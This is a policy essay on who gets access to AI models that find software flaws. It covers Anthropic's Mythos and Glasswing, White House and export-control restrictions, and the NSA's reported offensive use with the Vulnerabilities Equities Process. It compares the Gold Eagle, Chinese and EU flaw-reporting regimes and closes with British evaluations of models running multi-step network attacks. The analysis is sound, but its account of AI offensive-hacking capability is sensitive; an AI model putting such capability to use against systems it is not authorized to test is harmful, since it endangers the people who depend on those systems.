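Large companies with access to the model and the staff to use it benefited most clearly. The benefit was less clear for makers that received Anthropic's findings instead of the model. By November, curl's Daniel Stenberg had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

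Mosk argues that the restriction also works like an export control. Firms in China and Russia could not get the model, and relative to those firms, firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed. He worries that a country's software security will come to depend on its access to such models as well as its ability to build them.

That asymmetry is more between software makers than between populations. A hospital in Shanghai that runs Windows can install Microsoft's patches, while a family in Ohio with a router from a Chinese maker gets no such help. Still, governments and companies tend to buy from domestic suppliers for sensitive work, so a lasting gap between makers would become a gap between countries. Mosk's six months of data cannot show whether the current gap will last.

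His study also doesn't measure retention, the use of concentrated knowledge that critics fear most, because it counts only published flaws. If a company or an agency used the model to find a flaw and kept it for attacks, the flaw would have no CVE record, and catalogs of exploited flaws would include it only after someone noticed an attack and made it public. Such data would have missed EternalBlue for the more than five years the NSA used it.

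## Government control of access and the NSA's own use of the model

In April 2026 the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to more organizations. By October the government was helping to choose who got the company's least restricted models. By then the NSA was also responsible for rating such models and could request them early, and it was reportedly using Mythos for its own hacking.

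### From an objection to a customer list

In late April, Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 organizations to the 50 or so that already had the model, for a total of about 120. Unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, said officials opposed this over security concerns. Those concerns had an obvious basis, since Anthropic had disclosed the week before that it was investigating unauthorized use. One of these people said some officials also feared Anthropic would run short of computing power and serve the government less well. If that single unnamed source is right, the government was competing for the model with the organizations it wanted to keep out.

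Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organizations on 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil-liberties group, called this a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model.

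The government then let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations and later lifted the controls, according to Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, a Russian news summary. The partial release reportedly came on 26 June and covered more than 100 organizations, though that date and number are less well documented than the suspension.

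The government also asked OpenAI to restrict a model the same week. CNN's report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), cited one unnamed source who said the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small number of partners it had approved. In a memo reported by The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI confirmed most of this on 26 June, when it announced a limited preview at the government's request and said it had told the government who was taking part. Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction lasted less than two weeks.

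The most far-reaching claim came on 17 July, when CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that officials were now deciding which companies got new models, in a story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An unnamed White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model and that government testing is voluntary, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. Some retellings left out the uncertainty. For example, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI "now require government approval".

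Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can keep the formal decision and still ask the government first, especially after watching a competitor lose two products overnight. The strongest evidence of a government role is Anthropic's own description of the program it launched in October, in which it reviews applicants for the least restricted tier together with the US government. This shows that the government is involved in granting that tier of access, but not that it has a veto over every customer.

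### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several departments to build a classified test of AI models' cyberattack capabilities and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon.

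It then calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are still developing would be covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its chosen partners, which may happen well before any public release. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to everyone in June, only the developer and the government can use it to search for flaws until 31 March. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

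The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. The later export controls did not strictly contradict that sentence, because it limits only what section 3 authorizes and Commerce used a different power. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls them a stark contradiction, but it has a good point about incentives. A developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that the government can take its product off the market by other means. The leading companies all agreed to take part, so it's hard to tell how free the choice is.

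The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The threshold is classified but the framework isn't. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about a meeting on 4 August. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several offices would take part in the government's review, during which the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it.

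Companies at the meeting could not photograph the document and have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Smaller developers that weren't invited know even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described the list of trusted partners as a question mark for the public and much of the industry. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to join but unsure how. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to Adam Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the think tank's critique, so the two pieces are not independent sources.

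Later measures have not settled who gets a model early. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, also voluntary, on internal controls and outside audits. Days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists milestones that include an outside auditor by the end of the year and a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones concerns access to models or what agencies may do with a model they receive.

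### What is known of the NSA's use

The government has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own most sensitive networks. The model found flaws in classified systems during a red-team test, an attack that an owner orders on its own system, according to a US official cited in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). The official mentioned the test to correct the impression that an outsider had broken in. It isn't clear whether the flaws were in custom software or in commercial products that hospitals and banks also use. If they were in commercial products, the government learned of flaws that the public also needed fixed.

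The Financial Times reported in early June that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* gives the fullest summary of the report. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, one of whom was close to the arrangement and said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

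Headlines overstated this evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* put "against China and Iran" in its title, though the source had only described what the model would be good for. Nobody has publicly identified an operation in which the NSA used Mythos, and it was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers took part in any live operations. Still, the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it would be surprising if the agency had used the model only for defense. Ben Buchanan had predicted as much in general terms in April.

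The arrangement is odder because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that supplying the model to the NSA was exempt from the resulting ban. By that account, hacking a foreign ministry falls under neither limit, because one concerns surveillance of Americans and the other concerns weapons that select their own targets.

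Civilian agencies seem to have been slower to benefit. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 10 June 2026) reports that agency technology leaders complained they had no clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their networks. If both reports are right, the NSA had Anthropic's engineers on site while the agencies that run benefits and tax systems were still waiting for instructions.

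More national security agencies will probably use these models. On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, directing the agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. More agencies could then know about software flaws that remain secret.

### One agency, several jobs

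The NSA now decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, can be among the first to use them, tells American organizations how to defend themselves, and breaks into foreign networks. It also handles the paperwork for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

Each job could distort how another is done. The agency may get a model up to 30 days early if the director designates it as covered, so an agency that wants new tools has a reason to set the threshold low. The government also helps select the partners that scan their code first, and if the NSA relies on flaws in a certain company's routers, it has a reason to prefer that the company not be chosen. If the agency knows how to get past a common defense, it may also be slow to tell the people who depend on that defense.

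Still, there are good reasons for the arrangement. Few other parts of the government can judge whether an AI model's exploit would work against a well-defended network, and only people cleared to know secret techniques can handle a test built on them. The order requires the director to consult officials with no stake in spying, including CISA's. A low threshold is also the cautious choice, since it subjects more models to review before release.

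The U.S. Commerce Department has a civilian center for evaluating AI that could serve as a counterweight to the NSA. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In that condition, the center can't do much to check a rating by the NSA.

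AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in the encryption that protects messages and stored files. The NSA had something to gain from staying silent, because part of its work is to read other people's encrypted messages. In early December it chose instead to urge agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption at once, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

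The NSA's warning counts in its favor, though less than it may seem to. The agency did not describe the weaknesses, and an official would not name the companies, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. A joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". An agency can also exploit a weakness it has warned about. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies, including American ones, collect encrypted data they cannot yet read in the hope of decrypting it later. An upgrade protects future messages but not copies already taken. The public also sees only the warnings the NSA decides to give, so outsiders wouldn't know if it had kept another weakness secret.

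### Whether the VEP covers what the model finds

The executive order never mentions the VEP, so the 2017 charter presumably still applies. Under the charter, it makes no difference which tool found a flaw. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a popular email program, the agency should submit it to the VEP.

The difficulty is again the charter's exception for agreements with private partners. Under the order, the government's early access should be subject to "nondisclosure requirements". These would most naturally protect the developer's secrets, such as how its model works, but a broadly worded agreement could also cover flaws in other people's software, such as an email program. The wording of the framework would probably show whether such flaws are covered, so keeping it from the public has a practical drawback.

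If one of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA helps an analyst write a request that leads the model to a software flaw, it isn't obvious who counts as the finder or whether Anthropic's disclosure policy applies. An engineer with a security clearance could not simply email the software's maker about a flaw the agency had classified.

Early access could show the NSA which of its secret flaws others are likely to find soon, a situation the VEP was not built for. Suppose the agency already holds 100 secret flaws and runs a new model on the same software during its 30 days of early access. If the model finds 40 of them, partners will probably find most of those 40 soon after they get the model, and the other 60 are safer from discovery than the agency had thought. The NSA would learn this while the government is helping to decide who the partners will be, and it could use the 40 flaws while they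 still work. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but the order doesn't forbid it.

A month is short compared with the NSA's years of using EternalBlue, but it can be enough time to break in, and an intruder needs to do that only once. A later patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove spying software already installed.

The VEP is slow by comparison. The steps before a board meeting can take 13 business days, and the board usually meets only once a month. If the NSA finds a flaw in its first week with a model, the board might still not have made a decision about it when the partners receive the same model.

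The prospect of rediscovery within weeks also strengthens the case for disclosure, so a board that took early access into account should disclose nearly everything a model finds before its release. The published order lacks a simple rule that would achieve most of this by requiring the NSA to submit all such findings to the board before the partners get the model, even if a confidentiality agreement covers them.

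### The government's case

Officials want early access so that they can repair important systems before attackers have similar tools. The order calls for protecting federal networks and also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first list included few organizations of these kinds. A company has commercial reasons to begin with its largest customers, while a government can put a small water utility first because a failure there would harm many people.

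The security argument for a short list is also sound, given how quickly unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview, and the government can reasonably claim some say over access. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a model that threatens national security, and that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of any appeal, and wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. It warns that a president could secretly name his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, but offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

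The other half of the case is that the United States needs offensive abilities to strengthen its defense because adversaries may build similar tools, as an unnamed person close to Anthropic argued, according to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The framework can do nothing about those companies. It depends on developers who want to stay in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), adding that "China doesn't care about that."

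Rivals' AI tools are a strong reason to fix American systems quickly, but a weaker reason to use the same model to attack. Breaking into an Iranian network may reveal valuable information about Iran's plans, but it doesn't fix the software in an Ohio hospital. Better models also help rivals find the flaws that the NSA keeps secret. The claim that adversaries are catching up therefore supports early access for defense but weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

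Early access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets, and the NSA has lost such material before.

### Allies and companies outside the United States

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include organizations outside the United States. Ten days later, the export controls cut foreigners off from the company's newest models, and the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. An ally that had planned its defenses around Anthropic's offer learned that the US government could withdraw it without notice.

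The framework has not reassured them. It is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Close allies may have private arrangements with the NSA, as they do for other intelligence, but foreign software companies can't plan around arrangements they don't know about.

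Foreign manufacturers have a particular reason to worry about delayed access to a model. If a German maker of industrial controls has to wait, the NSA can search its products for vulnerabilities in the meantime. The NSA is allowed to spy abroad, and it is part of the government that helps decide how long the company waits. No foreign government or company has a seat on the VEP's board.

Allies benefit when an American company reports a flaw and everyone gets the patch. OpenAI's models helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and the finders reported them privately to PHP's maintainers in August. On 21 October the NSA advised organizations that could not patch immediately to take their sites offline. Germany, France and four other European countries temporarily took down some government sites, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could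 Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University. He considers America's lead in such models the most valuable defensive asset there is. But the Europeans did not control that asset, and they had to shut down services because they got the fix at the same time as the news.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued in June that American limits on access could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A foreign bank that can't count on an American model has a reason to scan its code with a Chinese model, even a weaker one. The bank can download many Chinese models and run them on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch them off.

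## Clearinghouses and laws that gather unfixed flaws in government hands

A government can learn about unfixed flaws without running an AI model, by asking or requiring others to report what they find. The United States opened a voluntary clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. On 11 September, the European Union began requiring makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are already using. China has had a much broader reporting duty since 2021. All three say they want flaws fixed sooner, but officials who receive these reports may also learn how to break into other people's systems.

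### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse opened 12 days after that deadline. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is supposed to keep participants from all scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches are most urgent. It will also use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws itself.

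Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. People can submit reports through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* accepts anonymous reports there. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports and merges duplicates, and reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE. Analysts at the institute then work with the software's maker. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency, the maker and the finder should publish at the same time.

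A clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of work by merging duplicate reports. If four companies run the same model on the same open-source library, its maintainer may get four differently worded reports of one flaw and have to read them all to see that they match. A clearinghouse can send a single report instead. When many products share a flaw, it can also tell every affected maker at once, whereas a finder might reach only the makers it knows about.

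Small organizations could benefit too. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, mentioned local governments, which may lack the staff to find and handle flaws on their own. The government also knows something about which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, which should help it decide what to fix first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government has an important job in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

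Lorenc expected most finders to keep reporting flaws straight to the maker rather than going to Gold Eagle first. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on disclosure for many years, told the same publication that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent" and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought the government could at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

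Industry had started similar programs before the government did. The Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena both involve leading AI companies and Glasswing participants, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. The administration didn't name the companies in Gold Eagle, though Anthropic had said it would take part. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already put in charge of warning people about flaws and the administration had since cut back. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have some interest in keeping this work in the private sector. But Moussouris also criticized the choice of Treasury, which has no history of working with researchers and software makers on flaws. Large banks were among the first to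 use Mythos, which may explain the choice.

Sorting reports better doesn't provide more people to write and install patches. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck" (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). He noted that CISA already lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and that federal agencies miss its mandatory deadlines. Moussouris thinks the institute's team also has too few analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. If the finder has told only Gold Eagle, the maker won't know about the flaw during that time, even though a government contractor knows about it.

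### Who can see Gold Eagle's reports

A thief who got into Gold Eagle's records could take details of flaws in many companies' products at once, much as the Shadow Brokers took many NSA tools. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies separately when one database has flaws from all of them. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf raised the same concern in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*.

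The government has only partly explained how Gold Eagle will handle reported flaws. At the launch, a senior White House official told reporters that administrators were still creating a system to pass flaws on without leaks, although Gold Eagle was already taking reports. By 29 July the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA described the software on 14 August and confirmed that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. But Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail on how it would protect companies that report flaws voluntarily. He thought this could make them hesitate, especially when a flaw has no patch yet.

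Hackers have since entered some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of Treasury, and an FBI database of warrants and background checks, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The break-ins have no known link to Gold Eagle, and a break-in at Treasury would not necessarily reach VINCE, because the university institute hosts it. But storing flaws at a federal agency does not guarantee that they are safe.

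Companies also want to know whether they could be sued over what they share. For legal protection, Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that voluntarily share information about threats. The official at the launch said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired. Congress then extended it, but only through 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

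The 2015 law also comes closest to barring agencies from using Gold Eagle's reports for attack. It treats a description of a software vulnerability as a "cyber threat indicator" and lets federal agencies use indicators shared under it only for certain purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems. But those purposes include responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, such as a terrorist attack, and an agency might argue that this covers some hacking abroad. It is also unclear how much of Gold Eagle the law covers. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advised companies unsure whether it applied to seek protection in their participation terms instead.

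The executive order has no such limit. The White House (2026) described Gold Eagle in its launch statement as a purely defensive effort and listed the Pentagon as a partner, but did not mention the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The order requires Treasury to consult the NSA's director on forming the clearinghouse, but does not specify whether the agency's hackers may read the reports. The NSA could help with defense because its staff can judge which flaws a foreign service would find most useful, but the same judgment would help them choose flaws for their own attacks.

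The VEP does not settle this either. It excludes flaws that the product's maker already knows about, so most flaws reported to Gold Eagle would probably not need a review. But if the clearinghouse found a flaw with its own scans, the government would know about it before the maker did, and the VEP's charter, read literally, would require a notice to the NSA, which serves as the VEP's secretariat. The government may make an exception for flaws it intends to disclose immediately, but it has not publicly explained how the VEP applies to Gold Eagle.

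There also appears to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received, merged or helped to patch. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether the program had helped. Anthropic's dashboard has gaps, but it does let outsiders see that patches are falling behind.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that provides hardware or software in China and learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report has to cover the product, the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. The duty applies even if no one has exploited the flaw and no patch exists.

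The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a patch, and they forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft but can't warn an American hospital about it.

Beijing says its rules are meant to regulate how flaws are discovered, reported, repaired and published, and to prevent security risks. Several of the rules fit that purpose. Makers must check a reported flaw immediately, fix it promptly and tell users how to protect themselves. The ban on early publication also resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure. The rules forbid organizations and individuals to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security, but that rule probably does not limit China's own intelligence services.

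*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, provides the best public evidence on where the reports go. It traces their route using Chinese government documents and websites. The ministry passes reports to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, and to a center under the police ministry. CNCERT/CC then shares flaws with a group of technical partners. These included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, as well as a security company and a university with past ties to military hacking.

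This shows that people who carry out attacks could get the reports, which is worrying, but not that they used them. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any individual flaw from a maker's report to an attack, which would be very hard for outsiders to do. Some of the partners also do ordinary defensive work and would have good reason to see the flaws for that purpose.

In its *Digital Defense Report* of November 2022, Microsoft observed that groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and judged that the new reporting requirement was a likely reason. That is possible, but the timing is weak evidence. One of Microsoft's examples, an attack on SolarWinds' Serv-U file-transfer software, happened in July 2021, before the rule took effect. Several examples involved flaws in foreign companies' products, and Microsoft did not show that those companies had reported the flaws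 to Beijing before the attacks. Chinese researchers might have reported some of them, or the hackers might have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft also knows only about attacks that somebody detected.

An episode from late 2021 suggests that the Chinese government wants to hear about flaws early. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used in software worldwide. The engineer followed the norms of coordinated disclosure and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The penalty gave other Chinese companies a reason to tell the government about a flaw as soon as they tell the product's maker, even when the product is not their own.

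AI makes the rule much more powerful than it was in 2021. If a Chinese router maker runs a strong model on its code and confirms 500 flaws, it must report all of them to the ministry within two days, though it may need a year to fix them. The government would benefit from the company's model without running a scan of its own.

### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, as planned. The reporting platform opened the same day. The duty covers everything from baby monitors to computer programs, including products already on sale, and national authorities enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the law's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

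A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a patch or another protection becomes available. The maker must also tell affected users. Makers must also report severe security incidents, such as a break-in to the system that sends out their updates.

The EU asks for far less than China does, although its deadline is 24 hours rather than two days. Makers do not have to report a zero-day if there is no evidence that a malicious attacker has used it, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains. They would not have had to report the flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, or most of the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own systems. The 24 hours start only once the maker is reasonably certain of an attack. The early warning need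 not explain how the flaw works, but it must at least list the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available.

The maker sends its report to the national computer security response team of the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team passes it to teams in other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at the same time as the first team. In exceptional cases the maker can ask for less sharing, and ENISA then sees only part of the report until the national team releases the rest, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Response teams in every member country could still learn of a flaw in a widely sold phone before a patch is ready.

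More than 50 security experts objected to this part of the law in an open letter in October 2023, when the draft required makers to report exploited flaws to ENISA within 24 hours. The signatories warned that dozens of government agencies would end up with a live database of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also feared that makers would become less willing to work with outside researchers if each discovery might trigger the 24-hour deadline. They asked lawmakers either to drop the duty or to forbid agencies to use the reports for spying or attack, set the deadline at 72 hours after a patch or other protection becomes available, and exempt flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited.

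Lawmakers met some of these requests. The final law requires evidence of a malicious attacker, so a researcher's test does not trigger the duty to report. The national team handles each report first and can delay wider sharing for security reasons. National governments had already proposed sending reports to their own teams before the letter appeared, so that change was not solely due to the experts. Makers still have to report within 24 hours, even before a patch exists. The law also lacks the express ban on using reports for spying or attack that the experts wanted.

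Under the experts' preferred timing, a report could arrive three days after the patch, too late to help hospitals that attackers had broken into through the flaw before then. A response team that hears earlier can suggest temporary protections, such as blocking a service at the firewall, and look for break-ins at other organizations. The EU's approach is easier to defend for flaws already under attack than it would be for flaws known only to a maker that found them with its AI model.

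### When a shared collection speeds repair

| | Gold Eagle | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody, but anyone may | Companies that provide network products in China | Makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| What they report | Any flaw, with a focus on open-source software | Any flaw in their own products | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
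| Deadline | None | Two days | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
| First recipient | VINCE, hosted by Carnegie Mellon | The industry ministry | A national response team and, usually, ENISA |
| Who else may see it | Affected makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, on terms not fully public | The police ministry, CNCERT/CC and its partners, including a state security bureau | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is available |
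| Ban on use for attack | Partial, where the 2015 sharing law applies | None that clearly binds the state | No express ban |

The amount of damage a theft could do depends partly on how many unfixed flaws a collection holds. If reports arrive at a steady pace and every flaw eventually gets a patch, there is a simple way to estimate this:

unfixed flaws held = new flaws reported per week × average weeks from report to patch

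For example, suppose a country's software makers find 100 flaws a week with AI and take an average of six weeks to patch each one. Under China's rule, the government would hold about 600 unfixed flaws at any time. Under the EU's rule, if attackers use one of each week's 100 flaws and the software's maker patches it in two weeks, officials would hold about two. A thief could still do harm with those two, since many other attackers may not have them yet, but far less than with 600.

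The formula also implies that Gold Eagle has to shorten the time to a patch to be worth the risk. If it attracts twice as many reports and patches take as long as before, it will hold twice as many unfixed flaws. At the same rate of reports, halving the time to a patch would halve the number of flaws it holds and make the software's users safer. Merging duplicates helps if it gives maintainers more time to write patches. The clearinghouse could warn users of abandoned software to switch to something else.

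A shared collection is most useful when no single party can fix the problem. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in Apache's logging tool Log4j, which was built into thousands of products, and many owners didn't know they had it. Telling only Apache would have produced a patch but left those owners to find out for themselves. A central coordinator helps much less when a company like Microsoft finds a flaw in its own product that nobody else knows about. In that case, an early report to a government mostly creates one more copy that someone could steal.

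The risk of attack also depends on who can read the reports. China's arrangement looks worst in this respect, because a security service can get flaws that makers must report. Gold Eagle lets companies report only to the maker, which protects those that distrust the NSA but makes the clearinghouse less useful. In the EU, the risk depends largely on how well each country separates its response team from its intelligence services.

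Some of this risk is avoidable, because an official setting priorities often needs to know which product has a flaw, how many hospitals use it and when the patch is due, but not how to exploit it. The exploit can stay with the maker and the few engineers testing the fix. Anthropic's public ledger shows that a finder can register a flaw without revealing its details, though a clearinghouse would need somewhat more than a hash to spot duplicates.

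Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance with an explicit ban on using reported flaws in attacks, as the VEP's critics know well, but the ban would give an agency's own lawyers and inspectors a rule to enforce. It could also help Gold Eagle get reports, because a company that sells software abroad has good reason not to share unfixed flaws with a government that might use them against its customers.

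## How long rival and open models leave the knowledge in few hands

A holder's knowledge stays exclusive only until somebody else can find the same flaws. On British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within a month of the Glasswing launch, and by July the best models anyone could download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On harder tests, Mythos Preview still had a real lead in writing exploits. By December, newer closed models could do things that one of the strongest models of the summer could not.

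### Mythos Preview and its closest rival

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking exercises and on longer attacks against simulated networks. No model could solve its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time. AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

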